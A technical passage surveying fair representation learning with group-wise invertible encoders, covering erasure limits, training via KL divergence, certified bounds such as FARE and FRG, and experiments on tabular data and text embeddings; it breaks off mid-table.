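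*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) makes a related criticism of domain adaptation. The theorems cited to justify matching distributions hold for a fixed representation and don't account for the information that a non-invertible encoder has already discarded.

### The code hides the group, not the person

With one bijection per group, anyone who has the encoder and knows a person's group can recover the original record exactly:

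X = f_A⁻¹(Z).

Someone who has the encoder but doesn't know the group can narrow the input to two candidates, f₀⁻¹(z) and f₁⁻¹(z). In the test-score example, a code of 1 belongs either to a member of group 0 who scored 1 or to a member of group 1 who scored 3. If Δ = 0, the only reason to prefer one candidate is that its group is larger.

The encoding gives individuals weak protection, because two people in the same group with different records always receive different codes. A code can therefore single someone out within a group as well as the original record could. A consumer who obtains the encoder and a list of people's groups can recover the original data. A data owner who needs anonymity as well as latent parity has to provide it separately.

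The two candidates also give every person a counterpart in the other group, namely the record that shares their code. Saillenfest used this to rewrite short biographies. One man's biography became a woman's, but the new text also moved his college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. Matching the distributions of two groups does not determine who should be whose counterpart, and infinitely many pairs of maps do it equally well. (What the choice means for the people involved is the subject of a later section.)

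### How much information a code can keep

How much information about the features can a code hold if it holds none about the group? Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, give an upper limit in terms of entropy. The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about a record in bits, so four equally likely records have an entropy of 2 bits. H(X|A) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the group. The limit applies to I(Z;X), the mutual information between the code and the record:

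I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A) whenever I(Z;A) = 0.

Perfect erasure means I(Z;A) = 0, which is equivalent to Δ = 0. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the encoder sees only X, that there are finitely many possible records and groups, with more records than groups, and that no record can occur in two groups. The last assumption means the features always reveal the group, as the clearly separated test scores almost always did.

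The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X).

The first term on the right is zero because erasure is perfect. The last is zero because the encoder sees only X, so once we know X, the code adds nothing about A. What remains is

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A) ≤ H(X|A).

An encoder reaches the limit exactly when H(X|Z,A) = 0, which means that the code and the group together determine the record, as they do with group-wise bijections. Since the features reveal the group here, H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A), so an encoder at the limit loses exactly H(A), the information in the group label. For two groups of equal size, this is one bit.

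Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reach the same limit without an invertible network. They train an encoder together with a decoder that receives both the code Z and the group A. They prove that I(Z;X) = H(X|A) if the decoder recovers every record X exactly and the code is independent of the group.

For finitely many records, bijections can achieve perfect erasure only if the two groups have the same list of probabilities, perhaps in a different order. Chowdhury and colleagues describe such distributions as permutations of each other. Suppose two equally large groups have these records:

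| Record | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Code | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Code 1 has probability 0.7 in both groups, so Δ = 0. Anyone who knows the group can recover the record from the code. The code contains about 0.88 bits of information about the record, which equals H(X|A).

If group 1's probabilities change to 0.4 for r₃ and 0.6 for r₄, no pair of bijections can make the groups match. Balunović and colleagues prove that the best pair matches the records in order of probability, which here leaves Δ = 0.1. To reach zero, the owner has to use a lottery. It could give code 2 to one in seven of the people with record r₁, which lowers the probability of code 1 in group 0 from 0.7 to 0.6. But code 2 in group 0 could then mean r₁ or r₂, so the record can no longer be recovered from it, and the code holds about 0.76 bits against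 a limit of 0.93. Applying the lottery to group 1 instead would keep only 0.72 bits. Chowdhury and colleagues choose the lottery by an approximate search and leave open which common distribution is best for unequal groups.

Continuous features are easier to match because a map can stretch one region and compress another until the densities agree. Saillenfest therefore replaces the permutations with one smooth invertible map per group.

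The assumption that groups share no records matters. Suppose the only feature is whether someone owns a car, and that 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 do. An encoder that uses A can leave group 0's answers unchanged and swap group 1's. Both groups then have the same distribution of codes, and anyone who knows the group can undo the swap. But if the groups are equally large, half the people with each code own a car, so a consumer who does not know the group learns nothing about car ownership from the code. The last term in the identity above is then nonzero and cancels all the information that the code holds for someone who knows A.

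### Information that a consumer cannot use

Even when features reveal the group almost perfectly, a code that keeps everything can be useless for the task at hand. An example from Balunović and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of map. Each person has two features, x₁ and x₂, and each group consists of two clusters, which we take to be equally large. The label Y is 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 if they don't. Balunović and colleagues encode group 0 as x and group 1 as −x, which reverses both signs. An alternative is to encode group 1 as (x₁, −x₂), which reverses only the second. The table gives the centre of each cluster before and after encoding:

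| | Group 0, left | Group 0, right | Group 1, left | Group 1, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (−3, 3) | (3, 3) | (−3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Usual label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code if group 1 becomes −x | (−3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| Code if group 1 becomes (x₁, −x₂) | (−3, 3) | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | (3, 3) |

Each cluster is a round normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so reflecting it changes its position but not its shape. Under both encodings, the two groups' codes have the same distribution, and Δ = 0. Both encodings are bijections within each group, so someone who knows A can recover every record from its code under either encoding.

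The difference appears when a consumer predicts Y from the code alone. Reversing both signs does not change whether they match, so under −x the label is 1 in both groups exactly when the code's two coordinates have the same sign. Even the simpler rule that Balunović and colleagues suggest, predicting 1 when the first coordinate is positive, is right about 99.9% of the time.

Under (x₁, −x₂), the signs of group 1's codes agree exactly when the signs of their features did not. The same code therefore means Y = 1 in one group and Y = 0 in the other. Since Δ = 0, the code gives no hint about which group the person belongs to. If the groups are equally large,

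P(Y = 1 | Z = z) = ½ for every code z,

and no predictor that uses only the code can do better than a coin toss. Unequal groups make this failure harder to notice. If group 0 is 90% of the population, the most accurate predictor follows group 0's rule. It is right 90% of the time overall, but wrong about every single member of group 1. It also satisfies demographic parity, so an audit of selection rates would find nothing amiss.

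*The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (2019) contains a similar case from domain adaptation. A flexible encoder matches two populations perfectly and allows perfect prediction in the first, but every prediction in the second is wrong. Restricting the encoder to linear maps solves the problem there but would not help here, because −x and (x₁, −x₂) are both linear. A preference for shifting one group towards the other, which Saillenfest's method includes because language models often represent a concept as a direction, would not help either. The shift that adds 6 to group 1's second feature matches the groups exactly and reverses the labels for almost everyone.

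The owner can steer the encoder towards −x by including Y in training, as Fair Normalizing Flows does, but that favours one task. Suppose another consumer wants to predict whether x₁ is positive. For that task, −x reverses the labels and (x₁, −x₂) works perfectly. If Δ = 0, a consumer who does not know the group cannot predict both labels perfectly from the code. The two labels nearly always agree in group 0 and nearly always differ in group 1, so a consumer who could predict both could tell the groups apart almost perfectly by checking whether the labels agree.

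## How are the encoders trained, and how is the guarantee computed?

Fair Normalizing Flows trains its two encoders on a loss that combines how far apart the two groups' codes are with how badly a classifier predicts Y from the codes. After training, the data owner computes Δ from the same densities used in the loss. Δ is only as accurate as the owner's estimate of how the features are distributed in each group. Two later methods don't need that estimate, but they weaken the guarantee or the codes in other ways.

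### One training step

Before training, the owner fits a probability density to each group's features. Depending on the dataset, Balunović and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians, a normalizing flow called RealNVP, or MADE, a network that predicts each feature from the ones before it. These estimates then stay fixed while the encoders f₀ and f₁ change. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of people from each group.
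2. Encode group 0's batch with f₀ and group 1's batch with f₁.
3. Compute both groups' densities at every code. For a code z from group 0, the density in group 0 comes from the person's own record. To get the density in group 1, run z backwards through f₁. This gives the record that a member of group 1 would need in order to receive the code z. Look up that record's estimated density and apply the volume correction.
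4. Average the log-ratios of the two densities:

   L₀ = average over group 0's codes of [log p_Z0(z) − log p_Z1(z)],

L₁ = average over group 1's codes of [log p_Z1(z) − log p_Z0(z)].
5. Let a classifier predict Y from the codes, and compute its loss L_clf.
6. Update the parameters of both flows and the classifier with a small step that lowers the combined loss γ(L₀ + L₁) + (1 − γ)L_clf.

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, training only matches the two groups and doesn't use the labels, so it can produce the useless encoding in the four-cluster example. At γ = 0, training only improves classification. Owners who want several tradeoffs between fairness and accuracy train several encoders with different values of γ.

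L₀ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from group 0's codes to group 1's. This divergence measures how much more likely group 0's codes are, on an average log scale, in their own group than in the other. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, because it mostly penalises codes that are common in group 0 and rare in group 1. Adding L₁ penalises codes that are common in group 1 and rare in group 0. The sum of the two divergences is the symmetrized KL divergence, J.

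In the test-score example, scores follow N(0,1) for group 0 and N(2,1) for group 1. Suppose f₀ leaves scores unchanged, f₁ subtracts a number b, and γ = 1. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, J is the squared distance between their averages, so J = (2 − b)². If training starts at b = 0 with a step size of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after 20 steps the averages are about 0.02 apart. A real flow is trained the same way, but with thousands of parameters instead of one.

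### Why train on KL divergence and not on Δ?

Although Δ is the quantity that bounds every consumer, it is hard to minimise directly. An estimate of Δ from a batch counts how often the best adversary guesses right, and a tiny change to the encoder usually changes none of those guesses. The count then stays the same, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the encoder. Balunović describes the adversary's guess as a "discrete thresholding decision", which has no useful derivative.

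Even the exact Δ can be too flat to train on. If the groups' average scores were 20 apart, Δ would equal 1 to more than 20 decimal places and would barely change if the groups moved slightly closer, while J would be 400 and would fall steeply.

A small J also guarantees a small Δ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that for any two distributions

Δ² ≤ ½ · KL(p_Z0 ‖ p_Z1),

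with KL measured in natural logarithms. Δ is the same in both directions, so we can swap the groups:

Δ² ≤ ½ · KL(p_Z1 ‖ p_Z0).

Averaging the two right-hand sides gives

Δ² ≤ ¼ · [KL(p_Z0 ‖ p_Z1) + KL(p_Z1 ‖ p_Z0)] = J/4.

(The proof in the Fair Normalizing Flows paper leaves the factor ½ out of the formula for total variation distance. With the standard definition of Δ, the quarter is correct.)

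With averages 0.2 apart, J is 0.04 and the inequality gives Δ ≤ 0.1, against a true value of about 0.08. At the start of training, J is 4 and the inequality gives only Δ ≤ 1. The bound can be much looser. Suppose group 0's codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and group 1's between 0.01 and 1.01. Then Δ is 0.01, but J is infinite because each group has some codes that never occur in the other. J is therefore good for training but a poor certificate, so the owner should go back to Δ once training is over.

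### Running the best adversary

The best adversary guesses the group with the higher density at each code. Since the flows supply both densities, the owner can run this adversary directly instead of training one.

Suppose training stopped with the averages at 0 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1. The densities cross at 0.1, so the adversary guesses "group 1" for every code of at least 0.1. That covers about 54% of group 1 and 46% of group 0, a difference of Δ ≈ 0.08.

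There is no such formula for a flow in many dimensions, so the owner estimates the two percentages by sampling. The owner takes n codes from each group, calculates how often the adversary guesses "group 1" in each sample, and subtracts one percentage from the other.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random values strays from its expectation, answers this. For one group, the chance that the sample percentage is off by more than m/2 is at most 2·exp(−nm²/2). If neither percentage is off by more than m/2, the difference is off by at most m. The two samples are independent, so both percentages are close enough with 95% probability when

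(1 − 2·exp(−nm²/2))² ≥ 0.95,

which rearranges to

n ≥ (2/m²) · ln(2 / (1 − √0.95)).

For m = 0.05 this gives 3,496 codes per group. An error of 0.01 needs 25 times as many, or about 87,000. The number of codes needed does not depend on the number of features or the size of the flow, because the adversary is a fixed rule chosen before anyone looks at the sample. The owner therefore only has to estimate two percentages.

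### Categorical data: sort and pair off

For categorical data the owner can skip training, because the best pair of bijections simply matches the two groups' records in order of probability.

Take three records with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in group 0 and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) in group 1. Leaving the records as they are gives Δ = ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3. Group 1's probabilities can line up against group 0's in three distinct ways:

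| Group 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, unchanged | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Group 1, rearranged | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Group 1, sorted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

To see why sorting always wins, suppose some pairing gives the more probable of two group 0 records the less probable partner. Swapping the two partners never increases the sum of the absolute differences. Repeating such swaps ends in the sorted order, so no other pairing can beat it. (Sorting takes no account of what the paired records contain, which matters a great deal to the people concerned.)

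Even the best pairing leaves Δ = 0.1 here, because a bijection can't split an atom (a single record with positive probability) across several codes. Group 0 has an atom of probability 0.5, and group 1 has none larger than 0.4. Whichever group 1 record shares a code with the 0.5 atom, the two groups' probabilities at that code differ by at least 0.1, regardless of how large the networks are or how long they are trained.

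Continuous data can also have atoms, which are single values shared by a nonzero fraction of a group. If 12% of one group and 5% of a second group report an income of exactly zero, and no other income is shared by more than 5% of the second group, then Δ is at least 0.07 however flexible the flows are. The data owner has to either accept this gap or give up exact invertibility and randomly map people with zero income to different latent points.

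Pairing by probability alone can also lose information about the labels. Suppose that the groups are equally large, and that in both groups people with the first record repay and people with the other two default. Sorting then pairs group 0's repayers (probability 0.5) with defaulters from group 1 (0.4), and group 1's repayers (0.2) with defaulters from group 0 (0.2). The best predictor on these codes is right 70% of the time, only slightly better than the 65% from predicting that everyone defaults.

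Balunović and colleagues therefore add a variant that divides the records by label and sorts within each part. In the example, it pairs repayers only with repayers and defaulters only with defaulters. Prediction is now perfect, but Δ is back at 0.3. No code that allows perfect prediction can have a smaller Δ. Half of group 0 repays and only a fifth of group 1 does, so a perfect predictor has a gap of 0.3, and Δ must be at least as large.

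### The certificate is about the estimated densities

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) calls *Fair Normalizing Flows* the state of the art in fair representations and points out that few other methods offer a bound for every downstream classifier. But the bound assumes that the owner's estimate of how features are distributed is accurate, which owners can rarely check. Every density in the calculation starts from that estimate, so if it is wrong, the computed Δ is correct for the estimated distribution but not necessarily for the real population.

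Suppose the owner believes that group 1's scores follow N(2,1), but they actually follow N(2.5,1). The owner subtracts 2 from them, and according to the estimated densities both groups' codes follow N(0,1), with Δ = 0. But group 1's codes follow N(0.5,1), so the true Δ is about 0.20.

More sampling does not reveal the error in the estimated densities. The two estimated densities are identical, so the adversary built from them always makes the same guess and detects no difference between the groups, even when run on real people. Because the densities are wrong, this adversary is no longer the best one, so its success on real people gives only a lower bound on Δ.

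Balunović and colleagues prove how much the error can matter. Let η₀ and η₁ be the statistical distances between each group's true feature distribution and the owner's estimate of it. Then

true Δ ≤ computed Δ + η₀ + η₁.

Applying the same bijection to two distributions doesn't change the statistical distance between them, so the errors in the estimated feature distributions carry over exactly to the codes. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two groups' true code distributions is at most the sum of three distances: from group 0's true codes to its estimated codes, from those to group 1's estimated codes, and from those to group 1's true codes. In the example, η₀ = 0 and η₁ ≈ 0.20, so the bound is as tight as it could be.

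The theorem would be enough to compute the guarantee if the owner knew η₀ and η₁. For continuous features, *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) explains why data alone can't provide a useful upper limit on such distances. If incomes were recorded to unlimited precision, two finite samples from identical smooth distributions would have no values in common. The same would be true if every income in one group had an even 100th decimal digit and every income in the other an odd one, but then the true distance would be 1. A method that is valid for all distributions has to allow for the second possibility, so it can never report a useful upper limit. Data can still provide a lower limit, since one good test is enough to show that two groups differ.

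The owner has to assume something about the shape of the distribution to get an upper limit. Jovanović and colleagues give two examples from density estimation, Lipschitz and Hölder continuity, which both limit how fast a density can change between nearby points. This is plausible for height but less so for income, which clusters at round numbers and tax thresholds. Nobody outside the owner's organisation can check the assumption without the raw data, which the encoding was meant to withhold.

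Categorical data with few possible records are easier, because the owner can simply count. *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) uses a result of Berend and Kontorovich for this case. If there are k possible records and the owner has n people from a group, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated distribution is off by no more than

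√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) + √(k / 4n).

With three possible records and 3,500 people per group, each η is at most about 0.038 at a joint confidence of 95%. If the probabilities in the sorted example were estimates, the owner could certify a Δ of only about 0.18 instead of 0.1. With 10,000 possible records and the same number of people, each η could be as large as 0.87, which makes the certificate worthless. Twenty yes-or-no questions give more than a million possible records, and reducing the second term to 0.05 would then take over 100 million people per group.

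### Counting instead of estimating densities

Jovanović and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Fair Normalizing Flows, therefore designed an encoder with few codes. They want a certificate that holds with high probability for the owner's actual, finite dataset, without assumptions about the distribution of the data or the type of model a consumer will train. The certified bound should also be below 1 on real data, since a gap can never exceed 1. Fair Normalizing Flows falls short of this standard because of its density estimates.

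The FARE method uses a decision tree as its encoder. The tree splits people by their features, such as whether they are over 24, and everyone in the same leaf gets the same code. The code is a typical record for that leaf, with the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. Training favours splits that separate people by outcome but keep the groups mixed, and a weight sets the balance between these two aims. Because many people share each code, the encoder is not a bijection, but it does not need a new applicant's group.

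With k codes, the best adversary's balanced accuracy is a sum that the owner can estimate by counting:

BA* = Σ P(Z = z) · max( P(A = 0 | Z = z) / 2P(A = 0), P(A = 1 | Z = z) / 2P(A = 1) ).

FARE puts an upper limit on each ingredient and uses a different part of the data for each:

1. From the training data, it computes a confidence interval for the share of each group in the population.
2. From validation data that played no part in building the tree, it computes a confidence interval for the share of each group in every leaf. This gives an upper limit on the adversary's success in that leaf.
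3. From the test data, it averages these limits over people and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The result is an upper limit S on BA*, and the certificate is 2S − 1. The intervals in steps 1 and 2 are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution and are valid for samples of any size. The steps share the permitted 5% chance of error, with 4% for the leaves and 0.5% for each of the others.

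FARE needs few codes because the validation records are divided among the leaves. Suppose a tree has 10 leaves, each with 1,000 validation records split evenly between two equally large groups. The true Δ may well be 0, but the interval for a group's share of each leaf extends to about 54.6%, so the certificate is at least 0.09. With 100 records per leaf, it is at least 0.29. More data help, and FARE's certificates were tighter for 1.4 million census records from the whole United States than for 166,000 from California.

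On a set of health insurance records, one FARE encoder had a measured gap of 26.2% and a certified limit of 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all their gaps stayed below the limit. The limit is somewhat loose, but it would also hold for classifiers nobody has thought of, assuming that future people come from the same population as the sample. The 95% confidence applies to one encoder at a time, so an owner who certifies 100 trees and releases the one with the lowest certificate can't claim 95% for it without a fresh test.

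### Choosing the limit in advance

FARE reports whatever limit the data support. With FRG, the method of Luo and colleagues, the owner chooses a limit ε and an acceptable chance of failure δ beforehand, and FRG either returns an encoder that meets them or reports "No Solution Found". FRG splits the data in two. On the larger part, it trains an encoder (a variational autoencoder in their experiments) while constraining the gap to stay below ε, and then trains an adversary to guess the group from the codes. On the held-out part, it runs the adversary and computes a confidence interval for its gap with Student's t-test. The encoder passes if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. If it fails, FRG does not try another one on the same data, because with repeated attempts a bad encoder would eventually pass by luck.

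To avoid failing too often, FRG trains with a safety margin, and the results are sensitive to its size. On census data with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, no encoder passed when training inflated its estimate of the limit by a factor of 1.5 or less. Every encoder passed with a factor of 2 or 2.25, but at 2.25 the codes were useless for predicting income, with an AUC of 0.50.

FRG allows continuous codes, and Luo and colleagues report that FARE's certificates are often several times larger than the ε an owner would want. But FRG's guarantee is weaker than FARE's because its proof assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained neural network. The t-test shows how well that network does on new people, but a better adversary could do more. In experiments, FRG kept the measured gap below ε in at least 90% of trials, as promised, but those measurements also came from trained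 models, so they could not have revealed a gap that only a stronger adversary would find. The t-test also makes the milder assumption that the sample is large enough for averages to be roughly normal.

Luo and colleagues also tried a version without an adversary, which limits the mutual information between code and group, but they judge it impractical. For ε = 0.2, it had to push an upper bound on the mutual information below 0.0044. This kept the measured gaps near zero, far below the limit the owner had asked for, and made predictions worse.

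Other certificates hold only if the consumer of the data uses certain kinds of predictors. *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (2025) trains an encoder against a limited family of test functions and proves that any predictor on the codes is fair if it is Hölder continuous, meaning its output can't jump between neighbouring codes. Many neural network scores meet this condition. Decision trees don't, and neither do loan approvals with a cutoff, because the decision jumps from refusal to approval at the threshold. An owner who releases data to strangers also can't enforce the condition.

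Among these options, a sceptical regulator should prefer FARE's certificate, because it is computed by counting people. An owner who wants flows could still use it. The flows would match the groups as before, but the owner would divide the space of codes into a few dozen cells and release only the cell each person falls into. FARE's counting procedure works for any encoder with finitely many codes, so it would certify the cells even if the density estimates behind the flows were wrong. The consumer could no longer distinguish between people in the same cell, and the released code would no longer be invertible.

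## How well do such encoders hide the group in practice?

On small tables of personal data, encoders with one bijection per group have hidden the group much better than adversarially trained networks, though not completely. The group is harder to hide in text and images. A 2026 method for such data brought one classifier's selection rates close together across groups, but a neural network could still predict the group from the codes.

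### Five small datasets

The founding evidence comes from the 2022 experiments of Balunović and colleagues with Fair Normalizing Flows. They used five standard datasets and dropped many features first, because densities are easier to estimate with fewer features. To measure the cost, they trained the same kind of neural network before and after this step:

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute | Features kept | Accuracy before dropping | Accuracy after dropping |
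|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 7 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Compas | Reoffending within two years | Race | 7 | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Crime | Violent crime in a community, above or below the median | Racial make-up | 6 | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Health | Index of ten-year survival | Age (over or under 60) | 9 | 80.1% | 76.1% |
| Law School | Admission | Race | 3 | 88.2% | 86.4% |

The encoder received fewer than one in twenty of Crime's 128 original features. On Health, dropping features lowered accuracy by four points before any encoding.

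The encoders also differed between datasets. On Crime, Health and Law School, Balunović and colleagues trained neural flows. On Adult and Compas, they turned all numerical features into categories and paired the two groups' records by probability rank. The best-known result for Fair Normalizing Flows, on Adult, therefore comes from a lookup table rather than a trained flow.

### Recovering sex from the Adult data

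Balunović and colleagues compared their Adult encoder with three adversarially trained ones: LAFTR (by Madras and colleagues), MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting. They attacked each of these three with adversaries from the family of networks used in training and with adversaries from outside it. The outside adversaries were either larger networks or networks that first applied a simple transformation to the codes. The adversaries' results are balanced accuracies, for which chance is 50%.

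| Encoder | Accuracy on income | Adversary from the training family | Adversary from outside | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL is the most worrying case. It hid sex perfectly from the adversary it was trained against, but another adversary recovered sex with 85% accuracy.

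A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on leakage. An encoder can lower that adversary's accuracy by hiding the group from one kind of network, without bringing the two groups' distributions any closer. Training can also fail because the encoder and the adversary have opposing objectives. When Balunović and colleagues repeated adversarial training 100 times on their four-cluster example, it rarely hid the group properly.

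Bijective encoders instead give an upper bound on an adversary's accuracy, because the owner can run the best adversary directly. Here the bound is 61.1%, but it holds only for the estimated densities. To test it on real people, Balunović and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to guess the group, and none exceeded the bounds. But such networks also give only lower bounds on the best possible accuracy, so a stronger adversary could in principle exceed 61.1% if the density estimates were poor.

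A balanced accuracy of 59.6% means that Δ is at least 0.19, and the bound of 61.1% corresponds to a Δ of 0.22. A consumer could still build a rule that selects men and women at rates 19 percentage points apart.

This also helps explain why hiding sex reduced accuracy so little. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) report in *FAIRSPLIT* that the base rates of men and women in Adult differ by 19.8 points. A perfect predictor of income would have a gap of that size, and a Δ of 0.22 allows a gap that large. A classifier using the seven features without encoding also achieved the encoder's 84.4% accuracy.

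The comparison is not entirely even, because each adversarial method appears at only one setting and with slightly higher accuracy. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) notes that accuracy comparisons can be unfair when one method guarantees its fairness constraint and another does not. Still, losing less than two points of accuracy on income seems a modest loss for cutting the adversary's success from about 85% to 60%.

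### When hiding the group is expensive

On Health, the encoder reduced a classifier's demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08, and accuracy fell by 3.9 points. This loss is in addition to the four points lost by dropping features.

Crime was much harder. Balunović and colleagues varied γ, the weight on matching the two groups:

| γ | Δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
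| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is 16 points lower in the last row than in the first, but the best adversary still predicts the group with a balanced accuracy of about 61%. A different flow architecture gave almost the same numbers, so the choice of network doesn't seem to be the problem.

Balunović and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the groups' different base rates. In the test data, 75% of the communities in one group have the positive label, against 16% in the other. A perfect predictor would have a gap of 0.59, so accuracy has to drop once Δ is below that.

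Base rates explain only part of the loss. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate. If the groups' base rates differ by 0.59 and their selection rates by at most 0.23, their error rates must add up to at least 0.59 − 0.23 = 0.36. That would still permit 82% accuracy in both groups, well above 69%. Some of the remaining loss may come from the features, since several of the six are closely tied to race, and some from giving nine-tenths of the training weight to matching.

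The Crime encoders also show how an adversary can infer the group when the latent distributions don't match. Every code has one possible source in each group, and the adversary compares how likely the two sources are. In one cluster of communities, an encoder trained only for classification paired real communities with practically impossible counterparts, whose average log-likelihood was −130.1, against −4.3 for the real ones. After training only for matching, the averages were −3.0 and −2.8.

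### What small tables leave untested

An owner has a reasonable chance of estimating densities well with three to nine features, but a photograph or a text embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Balunović and colleagues warn that the effects of poor density estimates are "still largely unexplored", particularly for high-dimensional data. When Parikh and colleagues retested the method in 2026, they again used its version for categorical data.

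High-dimensional data is a problem for the flows as well as for the density estimates. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* points out that an invertible network's code needs as many dimensions as its input, so flows require a lot of computation on such data. An ordinary encoder can shrink its input to the few dimensions that a task needs. The owner must also train a separate flow for each group.

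Later work with flows has not always tried to match the groups' latent distributions. *AdapFair* (2024) also gives each group its own flow, but it trains the flows to equalise the outputs of a particular classifier. This lets a company keep a classifier it already has. Because nothing forces the codes to match, the outputs of another consumer's classifier may still differ between groups. Saillenfest's group-wise maps for text embeddings do aim to match whole distributions, but they come with no upper bound on what an adversary could recover from real embeddings.

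### Why ordinary networks retain the group

Most encoders in use are neither flows nor given the person's group. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, prove that many of them cannot remove any information about it. If every layer of a network is deterministic and one-to-one, then

I(Z;A) = I(X;A)

at every layer. The reason is the same as for a single shared bijection, which leaves Δ unchanged: a one-to-one map only relabels the records.

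The condition is less restrictive than it sounds. Common activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid never map two different numbers to the same output. A layer that reduces ten features to five must map some different inputs to the same output, but it will almost never do so for two different records in a real dataset. An encoder can fall outside the theorem by adding randomness or by rounding its codes to a few possible values. Group-wise bijections also fall outside it, because they take A as an input.

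The theorem concerns the information in the codes, but a classifier may fail to find that information. To test how much a classifier could recover, Cerrato and colleagues trained eight kinds of encoder on six datasets covering income, credit, bank marketing and criminal justice. For each combination, they used 15 random splits of the data and 11 weights on fairness. They then predicted the group from the codes using AutoML, software that searches over data transformations, model types and settings. In total, they ran about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits.

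When the weight on fairness was high, AutoML did little better than chance at predicting the group from random or rounded codes. With deterministic, continuous codes, it stayed well above chance at many or all weights. One of the rounded encoders used no randomness, so rounding alone seems to be enough.

Most of the methods, however, looked about equally good when judged by their decisions. On COMPAS, an adversarially trained encoder led to decisions that differed little between racial groups, even though its codes still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this happens because a weak classifier also tends to treat the groups alike when outcome and group are correlated, so a small gap may reflect poor prediction more than successful removal of group information.

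The theorem doesn't explain every failure. Cerrato and colleagues also tried the adversarial encoder with ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and so can merge inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to this version, which still did not reliably remove the group. The codes from the one flow they tested revealed the group on all six datasets, but this is little evidence about Fair Normalizing Flows. That flow was their own earlier design, which sets one component to a constant and does not need to know a new applicant's group.

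### Erasing religion from text embeddings

The most ambitious test of group-wise matching, in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, uses online comments that mention a religion. Chowdhury and colleagues used an OpenAI model to encode each comment as 3,072 numbers, which they call GPT-4 embeddings. The protected attribute had six values: Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and other.

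Chowdhury and colleagues estimated how probable each comment is within its group, then applied their combination of bijections and lotteries to give all six groups the same distribution. They compared this method with five others, including two that protect only against linear classifiers. Their method leaked much less about religion than the others, and the original embeddings could be reconstructed about as well as with the other nonlinear methods. Toxicity predictions also depended less on religion, with little extra error.

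These results are encouraging but do not fully justify the word "perfect". On synthetic data with three dimensions and known sets of possible records, the method left no measured leakage, but it kept as much information as theoretically possible only when the groups' probabilities matched. For the comments, the probabilities came from kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around every observed point and becomes unreliable in thousands of dimensions. Leakage was measured by how well a standard neural network with default settings could predict the group, which gives only a lower bound. The map also covers only a finite set of comments, while a company would need to encode comments that have not been written yet.

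Simai and colleagues say practitioners face an uncomfortable choice between linear methods, which have proofs but protect incompletely, and nonlinear methods, which work better but lack theory. They tested their own autoencoder by removing gender from BERT text representations used to predict people's professions. It has a proof, but the proof's conditions concern the whole population, so a data owner with a finite sample can't confirm that the codes are independent of gender.

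### Fair decisions from leaky codes

FairSplit, the 2026 method of Shkabrii and colleagues, instead divides the dimensions of an embedding into a "Fair Space", which a classifier uses, and a "Sensitive Space", which the classifier does not receive. A dimension goes into the Fair Space if it varies less among people with the same outcome than among people in the same group. Training also reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the group, and increases the same measure for the Sensitive Space.

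Shkabrii and colleagues compared FairSplit with an ordinary classifier, and then trained a linear model and a neural network to predict the group from the Fair Space. The last three columns give balanced accuracy:

| Dataset and task | Parity gap, ordinary classifier | Parity gap, FairSplit | Linear adversary | Neural adversary | Chance |
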